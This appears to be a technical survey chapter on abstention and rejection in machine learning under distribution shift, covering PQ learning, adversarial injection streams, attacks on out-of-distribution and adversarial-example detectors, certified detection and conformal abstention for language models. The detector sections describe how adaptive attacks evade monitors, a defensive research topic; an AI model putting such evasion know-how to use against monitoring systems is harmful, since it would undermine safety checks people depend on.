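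Rejectron and the fixed-cost method both rely on a procedure that finds the classifier with the fewest errors on any dataset. This problem is NP-hard for many simple classes of classifiers, so no algorithm is likely to solve every case in a reasonable time. For example, a linear classifier that fits all the training labels is easy to find if one exists, but the artificial dataset in Rejectron's second step usually has no perfect fit, and minimising the number of errors is then hard.

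Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, make the task easier by letting the learner reject the whole test batch. It has to meet two conditions, each with high probability:

- If it accepts the batch, its classifier has an error rate of at most ε on Q.
- If the inputs in Q have the same distribution as those in P, it accepts.

The learner only needs to check for differences between P and Q that could affect a classifier from its class. Testing whether P and Q are the same takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of features, even in simple cases.

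One method compares moments, which are averages of the features and their products. The learner rejects the batch if any moment up to a chosen degree differs noticeably from its value under P. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial of that degree to the training labels and classifies inputs by the polynomial's sign. This works for rules that lie between two polynomials of that degree, provided the two are close on average under P. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the moments match, polynomials that are close on average under P are also close under Q, and the error stays low.

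Another method handles linear rules whose boundary passes through the origin. It estimates the boundary very precisely, then checks that few test inputs lie in the narrow region where the estimate leaves the answer uncertain.

Klivans and colleagues prove that such methods are efficient for several classes, including linear rules and decision trees, without any assumption about Q. But the methods require P to have a known, convenient form, such as a normal distribution or a uniform distribution over lists of +1s and −1s. Medical images do not have such a form. Even the efficient methods can still require a lot of computation, since 100 features have about 4.6 million moments up to degree 4.

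The larger drawback is that the second condition protects the hospital only if Q is identical to P. If 95% of the scans in a batch are ordinary and 5% come from a new scanner, the learner may reject the whole batch, even if the classifier reads the new scans correctly. A PQ learner would reject only the inputs in doubt. It could also decide whether to accept a whole batch, as the batch learner does, by accepting it only if it abstains on few of the inputs.

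### Why the two tasks are equally hard

*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, May 2026) proves that rejecting a whole batch is computationally equivalent to rejecting individual inputs if the learner has to work for every P. Any efficient batch learner that works for every P yields an efficient PQ learner, even though the batch learner doesn't have to identify the inputs that caused the problem.

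Suppose the batch learner uses m test inputs. If it almost always accepts batches from Q, its classifier is accurate there, and the PQ learner can answer on every input. If it often rejects them, its decisions help distinguish batches from Q from batches from P, which it nearly always accepts. The proof turns this into a test for single inputs by starting with a batch from P and replacing its inputs with draws from Q one at a time. The probability of acceptance falls by at least 0.003 over the m replacements, so at least one replacement lowers it by 0.003/m or more. With the other m − 1 inputs held fixed, the batch learner's decision depends on that one input and gives some information about whether it came from P or Q.

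The information is very weak. For m = 1,000, the resulting test might accept inputs from P only about one time in a million more often than inputs from Q. The proof therefore combines many such tests, each built for the inputs that reach a particular point in a large branching structure. Inputs from P tend to drift to one side and inputs from Q to the other, until the structure has divided all possible inputs into three kinds of region:

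- Where the batch learner accepts, the PQ learner answers with the classifier it supplies for that region.
- Where almost all inputs come from Q, the PQ learner abstains, which costs few rejections on P.
- Where almost all inputs come from P, any answer will do, because errors there contribute little to the joint error on Q.

AdaBoost, a standard method for combining weak tests, would not work here because it reweights the inputs each round. The batch learner might accept a reweighted version of Q and supply a classifier that is accurate for those weights but not for Q. Dividing the inputs into regions avoids this because the errors in the regions add up to the joint error on Q.

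The reduction is efficient only in the sense that it runs in polynomial time. The number of levels in its branching structure grows with m², so for m = 1,000 there would be millions of levels. The reduction also does not turn the 2024 methods for normally distributed inputs into PQ learners, because it runs the batch learner on separate regions of P, and a normal distribution restricted to one region is no longer normal.

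### Hardness and label queries

The equivalence means that known obstacles to PQ learning also apply to batch rejection. For linear rules and an arbitrary P, Klivans and colleagues show that batch rejection with error ε is at least as hard as ordinary learning of a rule that requires about 1/ε linear conditions to hold at once. At the time of publication, nobody knew a polynomial-time algorithm for learning a rule with even two such conditions. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, learning a rule with a large number of them takes much more than polynomial time. Similar obstacles apply to linear rules that leave a clear margin between the two classes. Without any shift, learning a single linear rule takes only polynomial time.

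These results concern computation, so a hospital could have enough scans for the PQ bound to be useful and still have no practical way to find the rivals that Rejectron needs. Engineers can use a neural network to search for rivals, as the handwriting experiment did in simplified form. But if the network misses a good rival, Rejectron may stop too early, and the error bound no longer holds.

Klivans and colleagues avoided the obstacle for linear rules by letting the learner ask for the correct label of any input it makes up, before it sees any test inputs. The learner asks about random points in all directions, multiplies each point by its label of +1 or −1, and takes the average, which points approximately at right angles to the boundary. It then answers only inputs far enough from the estimated boundary that the remaining uncertainty would not change the answer.

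Many inputs from P may lie close to the boundary. The learner therefore first applies a Forster transform, which stretches the space so that a reasonable share of the training inputs lie away from the boundary. It then repeats the procedure on the inputs it still cannot answer until only a small share of the training data is left. The whole process takes polynomial time for any P and Q.

With high probability over the learner's random choices, every answer the resulting system gives is correct. The system needs no inputs from Q in advance, so an adversary gains nothing by repeating an input. This is the strongest guarantee of any method in this section, but it holds only for exactly linear rules.

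The method also depends on someone who can label arbitrary inputs. Most random combinations of pixels do not look like scans, so a radiologist could not say whether they show a tumour. Asking only about realistic inputs could remove the method's advantage, since earlier work found that a learner whose answers must always be correct can need exponentially many questions if those questions are confined to a bounded region. Even with ten features, a 5% failure probability and a 1% limit on rejections, the algorithm as written needs about ten million labels in a single round.

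## Abstaining in a stream that an adversary can add to

PQ learning needs a batch of test inputs before it can decide where to abstain, but a hospital often has to handle each scan as it arrives. It may also have to learn from the same stream, without a training set known to be clean. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) introduced a model of this situation in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*. In their model, an adversary can insert any number of inputs into the stream.

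### The model

Before the stream begins, the adversary fixes the reference distribution P and the true rule. The rule gives each input one of two labels and belongs to a known class of VC dimension d. Each of the T rounds then has three steps:

1. The adversary decides whether to plant an input, which can be anything. If it does not, the round is clean and the input is a fresh draw from P.
2. The learner sees the input and either answers or abstains.
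3. The learner finds out the correct label, but not whether the adversary planted the input.

Mistakes count in every round, but abstentions count only in clean rounds, where the adversary did not plant the input. If abstentions on planted inputs counted, an adversary could fill the stream with doubtful cases and make the learner's losses as large as it liked. The learner can't tell which rounds are clean, so it can count its mistakes but not its clean abstentions.

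Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, give the example of a computer that guesses which way a program will branch and starts work on that branch early. A wrong guess wastes the work. If the computer abstains and waits, it gives up a speed-up on ordinary programs, but it gives up nothing on inputs designed to cause wrong guesses, because guessing would not have saved time on them.

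An oblivious adversary chooses the planted inputs and their positions in advance, while an adaptive adversary can choose them based on the learner's earlier answers and earlier clean inputs.

### "Knows what it knows" learning

An older model is stricter about both mistakes and abstentions. In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) let an adversary choose every input. They count every abstention and allow no mistakes, except for a small probability that the whole run fails. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) treats this as a case in which mistakes have an infinite penalty and abstentions a finite one.

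In one of Li, Littman and Walsh's examples, a bar has n regulars. One of them starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. A learner who doesn't know who these two are can list all n(n − 1) possible pairs, predict whether there will be a fight only when all the remaining pairs imply the same outcome, and otherwise abstain. Each abstention rules out at least one pair, so with 20 regulars the learner abstains at most 379 times.

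*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) shows that the model fails on even simpler classes. Suppose exactly one of the 2^20 possible strings of 20 bits is positive. If mistakes are allowed, the learner can answer "negative" until it is wrong, which happens only once. Otherwise it has to abstain on every new string until the positive one appears, which can take 1,048,575 abstentions. Allowing a single mistake also helps with harder classes, such as a threshold on a line with 2^20 possible positions, where it reduces the worst-case number of abstentions from about a million to at most about 1,450. But if the threshold can be anywhere on a continuous line, neither bound is finite.

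### Thresholds on a line

Suppose a patient has a disease exactly when a blood value between 0 and 1 exceeds an unknown cut-off, which is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. An adversary who knows the cut-off plants the value 0.5, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the cut-off, and so on. The learner can't predict any of these labels better than chance, so if it has to answer, it gets half of these inputs wrong on average, however long the stream. With clean inputs alone, the number of mistakes would grow only like ln T, where T is the length of the stream. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, but their Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes that an adversary can force by choosing the inputs, is infinite.

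Goel and colleagues' learner abstains in the gap between the highest value known to be healthy and the lowest known to be diseased. It never makes a mistake. The adversary's midpoints all fall in the gap, but abstaining on planted inputs carries no penalty. The i-th clean value can fall in the gap only if it is closer to the cut-off than every earlier clean value on the same side. At most two of the first i clean values are the closest on their side, and each of the i values is equally likely to come last, so the probability is at most 2/i. Planted values can only narrow the gap, so they cannot raise this bound. Over a million clean inputs, the expected number of clean abstentions is therefore at most about 28.

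### Measuring uncertainty by shattering

Abstaining whenever a label is in doubt does not work for the intervals of the previous section, where every new value was still in doubt after 999 healthy patients. The learner has to risk being wrong on some answers. With a single interval, it can answer "healthy" between any two healthy values until it makes a mistake. That mistake locates the interval, and the learner then only has to find its two boundaries.

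Goel and colleagues generalise this idea by measuring how much a mistake would teach the learner. Let ρ_k be the probability that the rules not yet ruled out shatter k fresh draws from P, meaning that they can label the draws in every possible way. Then ρ_1 is the probability that a fresh input's label is in doubt. In the interval example, ρ_1 is still 1 after 999 healthy patients. But the remaining rules can label two fresh values in all four ways only if both fall in the same gap, so ρ_2 is only about 0.2%.

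Blanchard and colleagues combine these probabilities into one measure of uncertainty:

U = 1 + βρ_1 + β²ρ_2 + … + β^d ρ_d

For each input, the learner calculates what U would be after each of the two labels. If both values exceed three quarters of the current U, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave U larger. In the interval example, with a large β, the label "diseased" would confine the interval to one gap and remove nearly all the uncertainty, while "healthy" would change little, so the learner predicts "healthy".

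If that answer is wrong, U falls to the smaller of the two results, a drop of at least a quarter. Since U starts at no more than (1 + β)^d and never falls below 1,

number of mistakes ≤ d × ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3)

The learner rarely abstains on clean inputs. If the remaining rules can shatter k draws whichever label a new input gets, then the input and those draws form a shattered set of size k + 1. The learner abstains only if the total weight of the sets that a new input extends this way exceeds U/2. For a fresh draw from P, this weight is at most U/β on average, because each larger set counts in U with one more factor of β. The probability of abstaining on a clean input is therefore at most 2/β. The weight for a planted input can easily exceed U/2, but the learner is not penalized for abstaining on planted inputs.

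With d = 10, T = 1,000,000 and β = T, the learner makes at most 480 mistakes and, in expectation, at most two clean abstentions, even against an adaptive adversary. Goel and colleagues' original algorithm worked on one ρ_k at a time, starting with ρ_d, and needed a new allowance of mistakes for each. Its stated bounds were d² × ln T mistakes and 6d clean abstentions, or about 1,400 and 60 in this example. Heinzler (2025) corrected inaccuracies in the original proofs in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*. The new learner's mistake bound confirms Goel and colleagues' conjecture that the number of mistakes need only grow in proportion to d.

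### The price of not knowing the clean distribution

The learner needs to know P to calculate each ρ_k. Edelman and Goel (2026) note in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that the obvious way to use clean samples instead would require a number of samples that grows like T raised to a power proportional to d.

A learner without clean samples must rely on the stream, which the adversary can distort. For example, the learner might estimate ρ_1 as the share of past inputs whose labels would be in doubt if the learner forgot them. The adversary can then add a thousand copies of one input. Forgetting any one copy leaves 999 others with the same label, so none of the copies counts as doubtful. The estimate falls even though the learner has gained no information about P.

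Edelman and Goel proved in February 2026 that some loss is unavoidable, even when the VC dimension is 1. For a million inputs, their construction uses a tree in which every node has 1,000 children. Nodes on a hidden path down from the root are positive, and all others are negative. The stream consists of 1,000 blocks of 1,000 inputs. Each block contains random picks from the children of one node on the path. Only one of those children is positive, and the next block contains picks from that child's children. One randomly chosen block is clean, and the adversary plants the rest.

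Suppose a new child appears before the positive one has come up. If the learner answers, it has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. If it abstains, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the block is the clean one and the abstention counts. The learner faces this choice often enough that its total error is of order √T, or 1,000. A learner that knew P would recognise the clean block and could abstain without penalty in the other 999.

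Also in February 2026, *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard) gave the first guarantee that holds for every class of finite VC dimension without knowledge of P. The algorithm runs a separate learner for every small set of rounds that might be clean and combines their answers. One of these learners has the right set, and the combination does nearly as well as that learner. In November, Blanchard and colleagues reduced the error to the lowest possible order.

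The table shows how the sum of mistakes and clean abstentions grows when P is unknown, leaving out constants, logarithms and the dependence on d.

| Work | Rules covered | Adversary | Growth | At T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues, 2023 | VC dimension 1; rectangles | Adaptive | √T | 1,000 |
| Edelman and Goel, February 2026 | Half-planes | Adaptive | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Yu and Blanchard, February 2026 | Any finite VC dimension | Oblivious | T^(3/4) | 32,000 |
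| Blanchard and colleagues, November 2026 | Any finite VC dimension | Oblivious | √T | 1,000 |

The November method lets the user accept more mistakes in exchange for fewer clean abstentions. For any α from 0 up to but not including 1, it makes on the order of T^α mistakes and d × T^(1−α) clean abstentions. Blanchard and colleagues prove that, for every VC dimension, there are classes on which no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. With d = 10 and a million inputs, the formulas give 100,000 clean abstentions for 100 mistakes, and 1,000 for 10,000 mistakes. The two counts are equal at √(dT), or about 3,200 each.

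These figures leave out constants and are not forecasts. At the balanced setting, the proven limit on mistakes is about 21,500, while the lower bound on mistakes plus clean abstentions is only about 3. The difference in growth is more informative. If the stream is a hundred times longer, the limit on mistakes with P known rises from 480 to 640, while √(dT) rises tenfold.

The method adds up weights instead of estimating probabilities. It considers every set of past inputs that could have any combination of labels if the learner ignored the recorded labels, and gives each set of k inputs the weight β^k, with β now well below 1. Copies planted by the adversary would dilute an average, but they cannot lower this sum. Each new input multiplies the sum by at most 1 + β and each mistake cuts it by at least a quarter, so the learner makes at most about 3.5βT mistakes over T inputs.

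Blanchard and colleagues bound the number of abstentions on clean inputs by counting how many inputs in a given history would have made the learner abstain if they had come last. At most about 2d/β would have. The clean inputs are exchangeable, so the learner abstains on the i-th one with probability at most about 2d/(βi). Giving older inputs more weight removes a factor of ln T from the resulting bound on total clean abstentions, but roughly doubles the bound on mistakes.

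### Adaptive adversaries and missing labels

The exchangeability argument reorders the clean inputs and leaves the planted ones as they are. It fails against an adaptive adversary, who might have planted different inputs if the clean ones had come in a different order. Blanchard and colleagues recover the trade-off, up to extra factors, for classes in which a few labels can produce only a limited number of different sets of remaining rules. Linear rules qualify, but with p features the bound on mistakes includes a term of order p^5 × (ln T)^5. For ten features and a million inputs, this term is about 50 billion before constants, so the guarantee is of little use for streams of that length. Nobody yet knows whether an adaptive adversary can defeat every learner for some class of finite VC dimension when P is unknown.

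So far, the learner has seen every label (full feedback). With censored feedback, it sees a label only if it answers. A history of only the labelled inputs would over-represent those the learner chose to answer, and its clean inputs would no longer be exchangeable. Blanchard and colleagues' learner therefore stores every input without its label, uses labels only after mistakes and restarts periodically. Against an oblivious adversary, this adds clean abstentions of order d × (ln 2T)³. In the example, that is about 30,000, nearly ten times the balanced figure, and the two become similar only at about a billion inputs. When P is known, the learner needs no labels after abstentions, because it updates only when it makes a mistake.

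A hospital often gets labels only for the scans on which its system abstains. A radiologist can label those scans, but nobody may check the ones that the system answers. Labels from abstentions are enough for "knows what it knows" learning, where every answer is meant to be right. A learner that is allowed some mistakes needs feedback on each one, or the bounds on further mistakes no longer hold.

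### Why the guarantees do not carry over to neural networks

The bounds are useful only if the VC dimension is small compared with the length of the stream. With P known and a million inputs, the bound is about 48 mistakes per unit of VC dimension, so it exceeds the number of inputs when the dimension is above about 21,000. The VC dimension of neural networks generally grows with the number of weights, which is in the billions for large networks.

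The learners also have to determine which sets of inputs the remaining rules can shatter, whereas training a network produces a single rule. Blanchard and colleagues say the running time would typically be exponential in d. Even with d = 10, a history of a million inputs has about 3 × 10^53 subsets of size ten.

Every label must also be correct, since a single wrong one can permanently eliminate the true rule. Heinzler allows random label errors, so the learner needs repeated evidence before it discards a rule. But Heinzler proves error bounds only for thresholds.

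Finally, letting a system abstain on planted inputs without penalty makes sense for attacks but not for every unfamiliar input. If a hospital replaces its scanner and P does not include images from the new machine, every new scan counts as planted. The system could then abstain on every patient from that day on without penalty.

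## Detectors against inputs made to deceive them

The learners in the previous section tolerate planted inputs, but nobody can run them on a large neural network. A hospital that uses such a network usually has a detector with a fixed threshold, and an attacker can design inputs that get past it. Researchers call an attack adaptive if its designer took the detector into account.

An attacker may want to make an unfamiliar input look familiar. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that slows down when its detector flags fog over the road. If an attacker alters the camera image so that the detector accepts it, the car does not slow down. An attacker may instead want a wrong answer to a familiar-looking input. For example, a tiny alteration to a tumour scan might make the classifier answer "no tumour" even though the scan looks unchanged to a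 radiologist. Such an input, called an adversarial example, has to fool the classifier and pass the detector. The system can handle it safely by flagging it or by answering correctly, but the fog has no correct label, so the detector must flag it.

Tests of both kinds limit how far the attacker may change an image. One limit applies to each pixel value. A limit of 4/255 means no value may change by more than 4 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Another limit applies to the Euclidean distance between the original and changed images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

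### Ten detectors in 2017

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven recent papers and got past all of them. They considered attackers who did not know about the detector, attackers who knew how it worked but had no access to the trained version, and attackers with full access. Against attackers with full access, five of the detectors gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

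One of the ten detectors added a class for adversarial examples to a classifier of handwritten digits. It caught 98.5% of altered images when the attacker ignored the detector. When the attacker took the detector into account, every attempt succeeded, and the average change to the image was only 10% larger than for an undefended classifier. Keeping the trained detector secret did not help much. Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy on different images, and 98% of their attacks on the copy also worked on the original.

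Some detectors relied on a quirk of the digit images, in which pixels near the border are almost always exactly zero. Typical attacks changed these pixels slightly, so the detectors worked on digits but not on colour photographs. Another detector flagged images whose features had a low estimated density. For colour photographs, the altered image had a higher density than the original 80% of the time, so density was as misleading here as in section 2. A standard statistical test on whole batches also failed to distinguish 10,000 altered photographs from ordinary ones.

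A detector may survive a test only because the attack was weak. One detector caught 99% of images from simple attacks but only 81% from a stronger one, even though the detector had a false alarm rate of 28% and the attack was not designed to evade it. Another detector still caught 60% of the altered images in Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack, and they had to redesign the attack to defeat it.

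### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that detecting altered images and classifying them correctly are closer in difficulty than they seem. Many researchers had turned to detection because they thought it was easier.

Suppose a system with a detector handles a scan x robustly up to a distance ε. This means that it reads x itself correctly and that it either reads correctly or rejects every altered version within ε. Now let an attacker change x by at most ε/2. Tramèr uses the system to build a classifier that never rejects:

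1. Run the system on the altered scan. If it answers, give that answer.
2. If it rejects, search all images within ε/2 of the altered scan for one that the system answers, and give that answer.

The search always finds an image, because the original scan x is within ε/2 of the altered one and the system labels x. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 from the altered scan, which is at most ε/2 from x, so the image is within ε of x by the triangle inequality. The system never gives a wrong label within that distance, so the image's label must be correct. The same reasoning applies if the system gives a label in the first step. The new classifier therefore correctly labels every alteration of up to ε/2 to any scan that the original system handles robustly up to ε.

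Error-correcting codes have the same property. If a sender writes 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, a receiver can detect up to two wrong digits, because it takes three to turn one codeword into the other. But the receiver can correct only one wrong digit, by choosing the closer codeword.

The reduction also works in reverse. Given a classifier robust up to ε/2, one can build a detector robust up to ε by rejecting any input that has a differently classified image within ε/2 of it. However, this detector also rejects ordinary scans near a boundary between classes, so its accuracy on unaltered scans is only guaranteed to match the classifier's accuracy under attack.

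Tramèr uses the first result to check published claims. Suppose a paper reports 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 for a detector on CIFAR-10 photographs, counting both correct answers and rejections of altered images as successes. This implies that a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists, but the best known classifier reached about 79%. The claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied a classifier far better than any known. One paper reported 75% at a Euclidean distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Another reported at least 74% for handwritten digits at a distance greater than the average gap between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often replace one digit with another.

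Most of these detectors had been tested only against attacks that were not designed to evade them, which probably explains the high figures. But the theorem does not prove any of the claims false, because the search in the second step is far too slow for a neural network. An efficient robust detector could therefore exist even if no efficient classifier matched it. Tramèr doubts that this explains the claims, because a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. On CIFAR-10, for example, training can already make a classifier fully robust on the training images, but much of that robustness does not carry over to new ones. This is a reason to be suspicious of the detection claims, though better classifiers would make larger claims believable.

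The theorem also allows detectors a real advantage, since they may cover twice the distance that classifiers can. It requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, which rules out the usual measure for attacks that cover part of an image with a patch. The theorem doesn't apply to attempts to hide fog or a new disease from a detector, because the proof needs each original image to have a correct label that the system already gives.

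### Adaptive attacks on newer detectors

Gursoy and Mansard tested their detector, TriScore, against an attacker with full access. TriScore combines an energy score with measures of how close the classifier is to changing its answer and how much its prediction changes when the image is flipped or cropped. They set the threshold to flag 5% of unaltered ImageNet photographs and let the attacker change each pixel value by at most 4/255. The table gives the share of altered photographs that the classifier got wrong and TriScore did not flag.

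| Classifier | Attack ignores the detector | Attack takes the detector into account |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 86.5% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 99.3% |

TriScore got its best result on Swin-T against a non-adaptive attack, which was not designed to evade the detector, and its worst result on the same classifier against an adaptive attack, which was. A test with a non-adaptive attack therefore gives little idea of how the detector will do against an adaptive one. The 16.3% also depends on the choice of attack. Across ten standard non-adaptive attacks, TriScore flagged only 6% to 13% of altered images, depending on the classifier.

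The adaptive attack made the classifiers misclassify at least 99.7% of the photographs they had originally classified correctly. TriScore was the only detector Gursoy and Mansard had designed the altered images to deceive, but the same images also passed five other common detectors at least 99% of the time. Replacing TriScore with any of these five would therefore not have stopped the attack.

These were all altered photographs of familiar objects. *RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2024) also altered unfamiliar images, making them look more familiar and the familiar ones less so. The changes were limited to 2/255 for medical scans and other high-resolution images and 8/255 for small ones. Five detectors without special training had average AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.90 on unaltered images and between 0.003 and 0.037 under attack. An AUROC near zero means that the detector rated almost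 every unfamiliar image as more familiar than almost every familiar one. On brain scans, one detector's AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.015.

### Training on altered images

The most common defence is adversarial training. At each step, the training program alters the images to make the network's error as large as possible within the permitted distance, then adjusts the network to handle the altered images. To train a detector this way, engineers also need examples of unfamiliar images, and they have to guess what those will look like.

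Mirzaei and colleagues' method, RODEO, makes its own out-of-distribution examples. It looks up words close to the name of a familiar object, such as "nail" for "screw", or adds a defect, as in "broken screw". An image generator then alters pictures of the familiar object to match the new words, and a filter removes any results that still look like the original object. Adversarial training teaches a network to separate the original pictures from the generated ones.

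Across 11 datasets, RODEO averaged an AUROC of 0.837 on unaltered images and 0.635 under attack. On CT scans of the head, it scored 0.873 and 0.686. The results under attack are a large improvement on values near zero, but detection is still weak. If the scores of altered familiar and unfamiliar images were normally distributed with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.635 that flagged 5% of the familiar images would miss about 88% of the unfamiliar ones. A detector might do better in practice if the attacker could alter only the unfamiliar images.

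The training also lowered performance without an attack. On the brain scans where another detector had reached 0.999, RODEO reached only 0.763 without an attack and 0.684 under attack. A hospital that considers attacks unlikely might reasonably prefer the other detector, even though it is fragile under attack.

Much of the protection depends on the choice of example outliers. When ordinary photographs replaced the generated images, the same training gave an AUROC of 0.618 on unaltered head scans and 0.013 under attack. With RODEO's own examples, the AUROC under attack was still only 0.149 on a collection of industrial parts with small defects. So adversarial training has the weakness that section 3 described for detectors tuned on sample outliers, and a poor choice of samples lowers detection performance more under attack.

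An engineer also has to decide which attacks to train against. ATOM, an earlier method, altered only the unfamiliar images during training. Lyons Keenan and colleagues point out that this leaves a detector vulnerable to attacks that alter familiar images so that it flags them. In one test by Mirzaei and colleagues that altered both kinds of image, ATOM's AUROC fell to 0.026. Training on both kinds of alteration does not guarantee robustness. ALOE, which did so, fell from 0.978 to 0.050 in one case. HALO, the method of Lyons Keenan and colleagues, also trains on both and adds a term that limits the loss of performance on unaltered images. Its average AUROC under attack was about 7 percentage points higher than the next best method's.

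### Detectors with proofs

A certified detector comes with a proof that no altered version of a given input within a stated distance of the original will get past it, whatever method the attacker uses, whereas an experiment can show only that particular attacks failed.

Interval bounds are one way to obtain such a proof. They replace each pixel value with a range and calculate the range of values each unit of the network could produce. For example, if pixel a is 0.50 ± 0.01 and pixel b is 0.20 ± 0.01, a unit that computes 2a − 3b produces 0.40 ± 0.05. The next layer starts from this wider range, and the last layer gives a range for the detector's score. If the whole range lies on the "unfamiliar" side of the threshold, no permitted change can make the detector accept the image.

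This calculation takes only about twice as long as running the network normally. But the ranges grow from layer to layer because the method assumes every unit reaches its worst value at the same time, even when no single image could cause that. They soon become too wide to prove anything unless engineers train the network to keep them narrow, which usually makes the network less accurate.

Certified accuracy is much lower than the accuracy measured in experiments. Tramèr cites a classifier with a certified robust accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation distance of 4/255, about half the 79% that the best uncertified classifier reached in tests. His reduction implies that a slow detector exists with 39% accuracy at 8/255. An efficient certified detector reached 37% at 8/255, which fits the prediction that a detector can match a classifier's accuracy at about twice the distance.

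Randomised smoothing can certify a detector without looking inside the network. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and flags the image if more than half of the copies score as unfamiliar. Suppose the noise in each pixel value is normal with standard deviation σ, and 90% of the noisy copies of an unfamiliar scan score as unfamiliar. If an attacker moves the scan by a Euclidean distance r, the distribution of noisy copies moves by the same distance. The two distributions overlap, which limits how much any probability can change. The share of copies that score as unfamiliar is still at least

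Φ(1.28 − r/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ(1.28) is 90%. This share stays above one half as long as r is less than 1.28σ. Apart from sampling error, the detector will therefore flag every altered version of the scan within that distance.

The certified distance is small for large images. It is 0.32 when pixel values run from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.25. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an attacker can exceed 0.32 by changing each one by less than a quarter of a brightness step. The attacks on TriScore could change each value by up to four steps. More noise increases the certified distance but hides details that the detector needs.

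The detector also has to score every noisy copy. If 1,000 copies all score as unfamiliar, the binomial bound from section 1 gives 95% confidence that at least 99.7% of all possible noisy copies would too, for a certified distance of about 2.7σ. With 10,000 copies, the distance rises only to about 3.4σ.

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, score noisy copies of each image without seeking a certificate. Their detector uses the median score and how much the scores vary, since scores of unfamiliar images tend to be less stable under noise. They report AUROCs under attack up to 40 percentage points higher than those of earlier methods, though a stronger attack than the ones they tried could reduce the gain.

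Both kinds of certificate start from an image that the system already handles correctly. They can show that a flagged scan will stay flagged after a small change, but they offer no protection against an unfamiliar scan that the detector accepts even before any change. An attacker who can choose any image can search for such a scan.

### False alarms and misses under attack

The guarantee on false alarms holds however many altered scans an attacker submits. The hospital has already fixed the threshold using calibration scans from P, and the altered scans change neither the threshold nor the scores of ordinary patients, so a new scan from P still has a 5% chance of setting off the detector. But the attacker can break this guarantee by tampering with the calibration set or the detector, for instance by planting a hidden trigger during training.

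The guarantee also does not cover an ordinary patient's scan that the attacker has altered, because that scan no longer comes from P. An attacker could overload the radiologists by altering healthy patients' scans so that the detector flags them, while the false alarm rate on unaltered scans stayed at 5%.

The miss rate, by contrast, is an average over inputs that the attacker chooses. In the repeated-error attack, an attacker who finds one unfamiliar scan that passes the detector can submit it repeatedly and bring the miss rate to 100%. Removing duplicates does not stop an adaptive attack, because the attacker can prepare a different scan each time.

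Inputs that evade the detector weaken the guarantee from the composition inequality in section 5. Suppose the joint error on ordinary scans is 1% and the attacker's scans produce an undetected error 97% of the time. If the attacker supplies 1% of all scans, the overall joint error is about 2%. If the attacker supplies 10%, it is 10.6%. Without a reliable bound on the miss rate, the hospital can limit the damage only by limiting the attacker's share of scans, for example by controlling who may submit them.

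Monitoring the number of flags may not reveal the attack either, because that number can fall slightly when the attack begins. On three of the four classifiers that Gursoy and Mansard tested, the detector flagged at most 4% of the adaptively altered photographs, compared with 5% of the unaltered ones.

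## Abstention in language models

A language model's answers are harder to check than a scan classifier's. The classifier outputs one label from a fixed list, so anyone who knows the correct label can check it, but a language model writes free text. "1pm to 4pm" and a paragraph that ends with those hours are the same answer, and a judge, usually another language model, has to match them. The reference distribution is also harder to define, because people use the same chatbot for homework, legal questions and code, and any set of calibration prompts covers only a few of its uses.

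A language model can also report its confidence as a number, and a user can count any answer below a chosen threshold as an abstention. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on questions about images, some of which were unanswerable. The model abstained on 53% of the unanswerable questions and got 66% of the answerable ones right. A sequence of agents built on the same model abstained on 91% of the unanswerable questions but got only 46% of the answerable ones right.

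### Conformal abstention

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, use agreement between repeated answers in place of stated confidence. They want to limit hallucinations, which are confident and plausible but false answers. In the version they tested, the method works as follows:

1. Generate one answer by always taking the most likely next word, then ten more with some randomness.
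2. Ask the same model how similar each of the ten is to the first, given the question. The number of matches is the score.
3. Do this for n calibration questions with known answers, and have a judge mark each first answer right or wrong.
4. Choose the lowest threshold at which (wrong answers given + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α, the permitted error rate.
5. Answer a new question if its score reaches the threshold, and otherwise abstain.

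With 999 calibration questions and a limit of 5%, the system may answer at most 49 of them wrongly, because the calculation adds 1 to the error count as if the new question were also answered wrongly. This makes the threshold at least as strict as one that allows 50 errors among all 1,000 questions, including the new one. If the questions are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the new one, so the chance that the system answers it wrongly is at most 5%.

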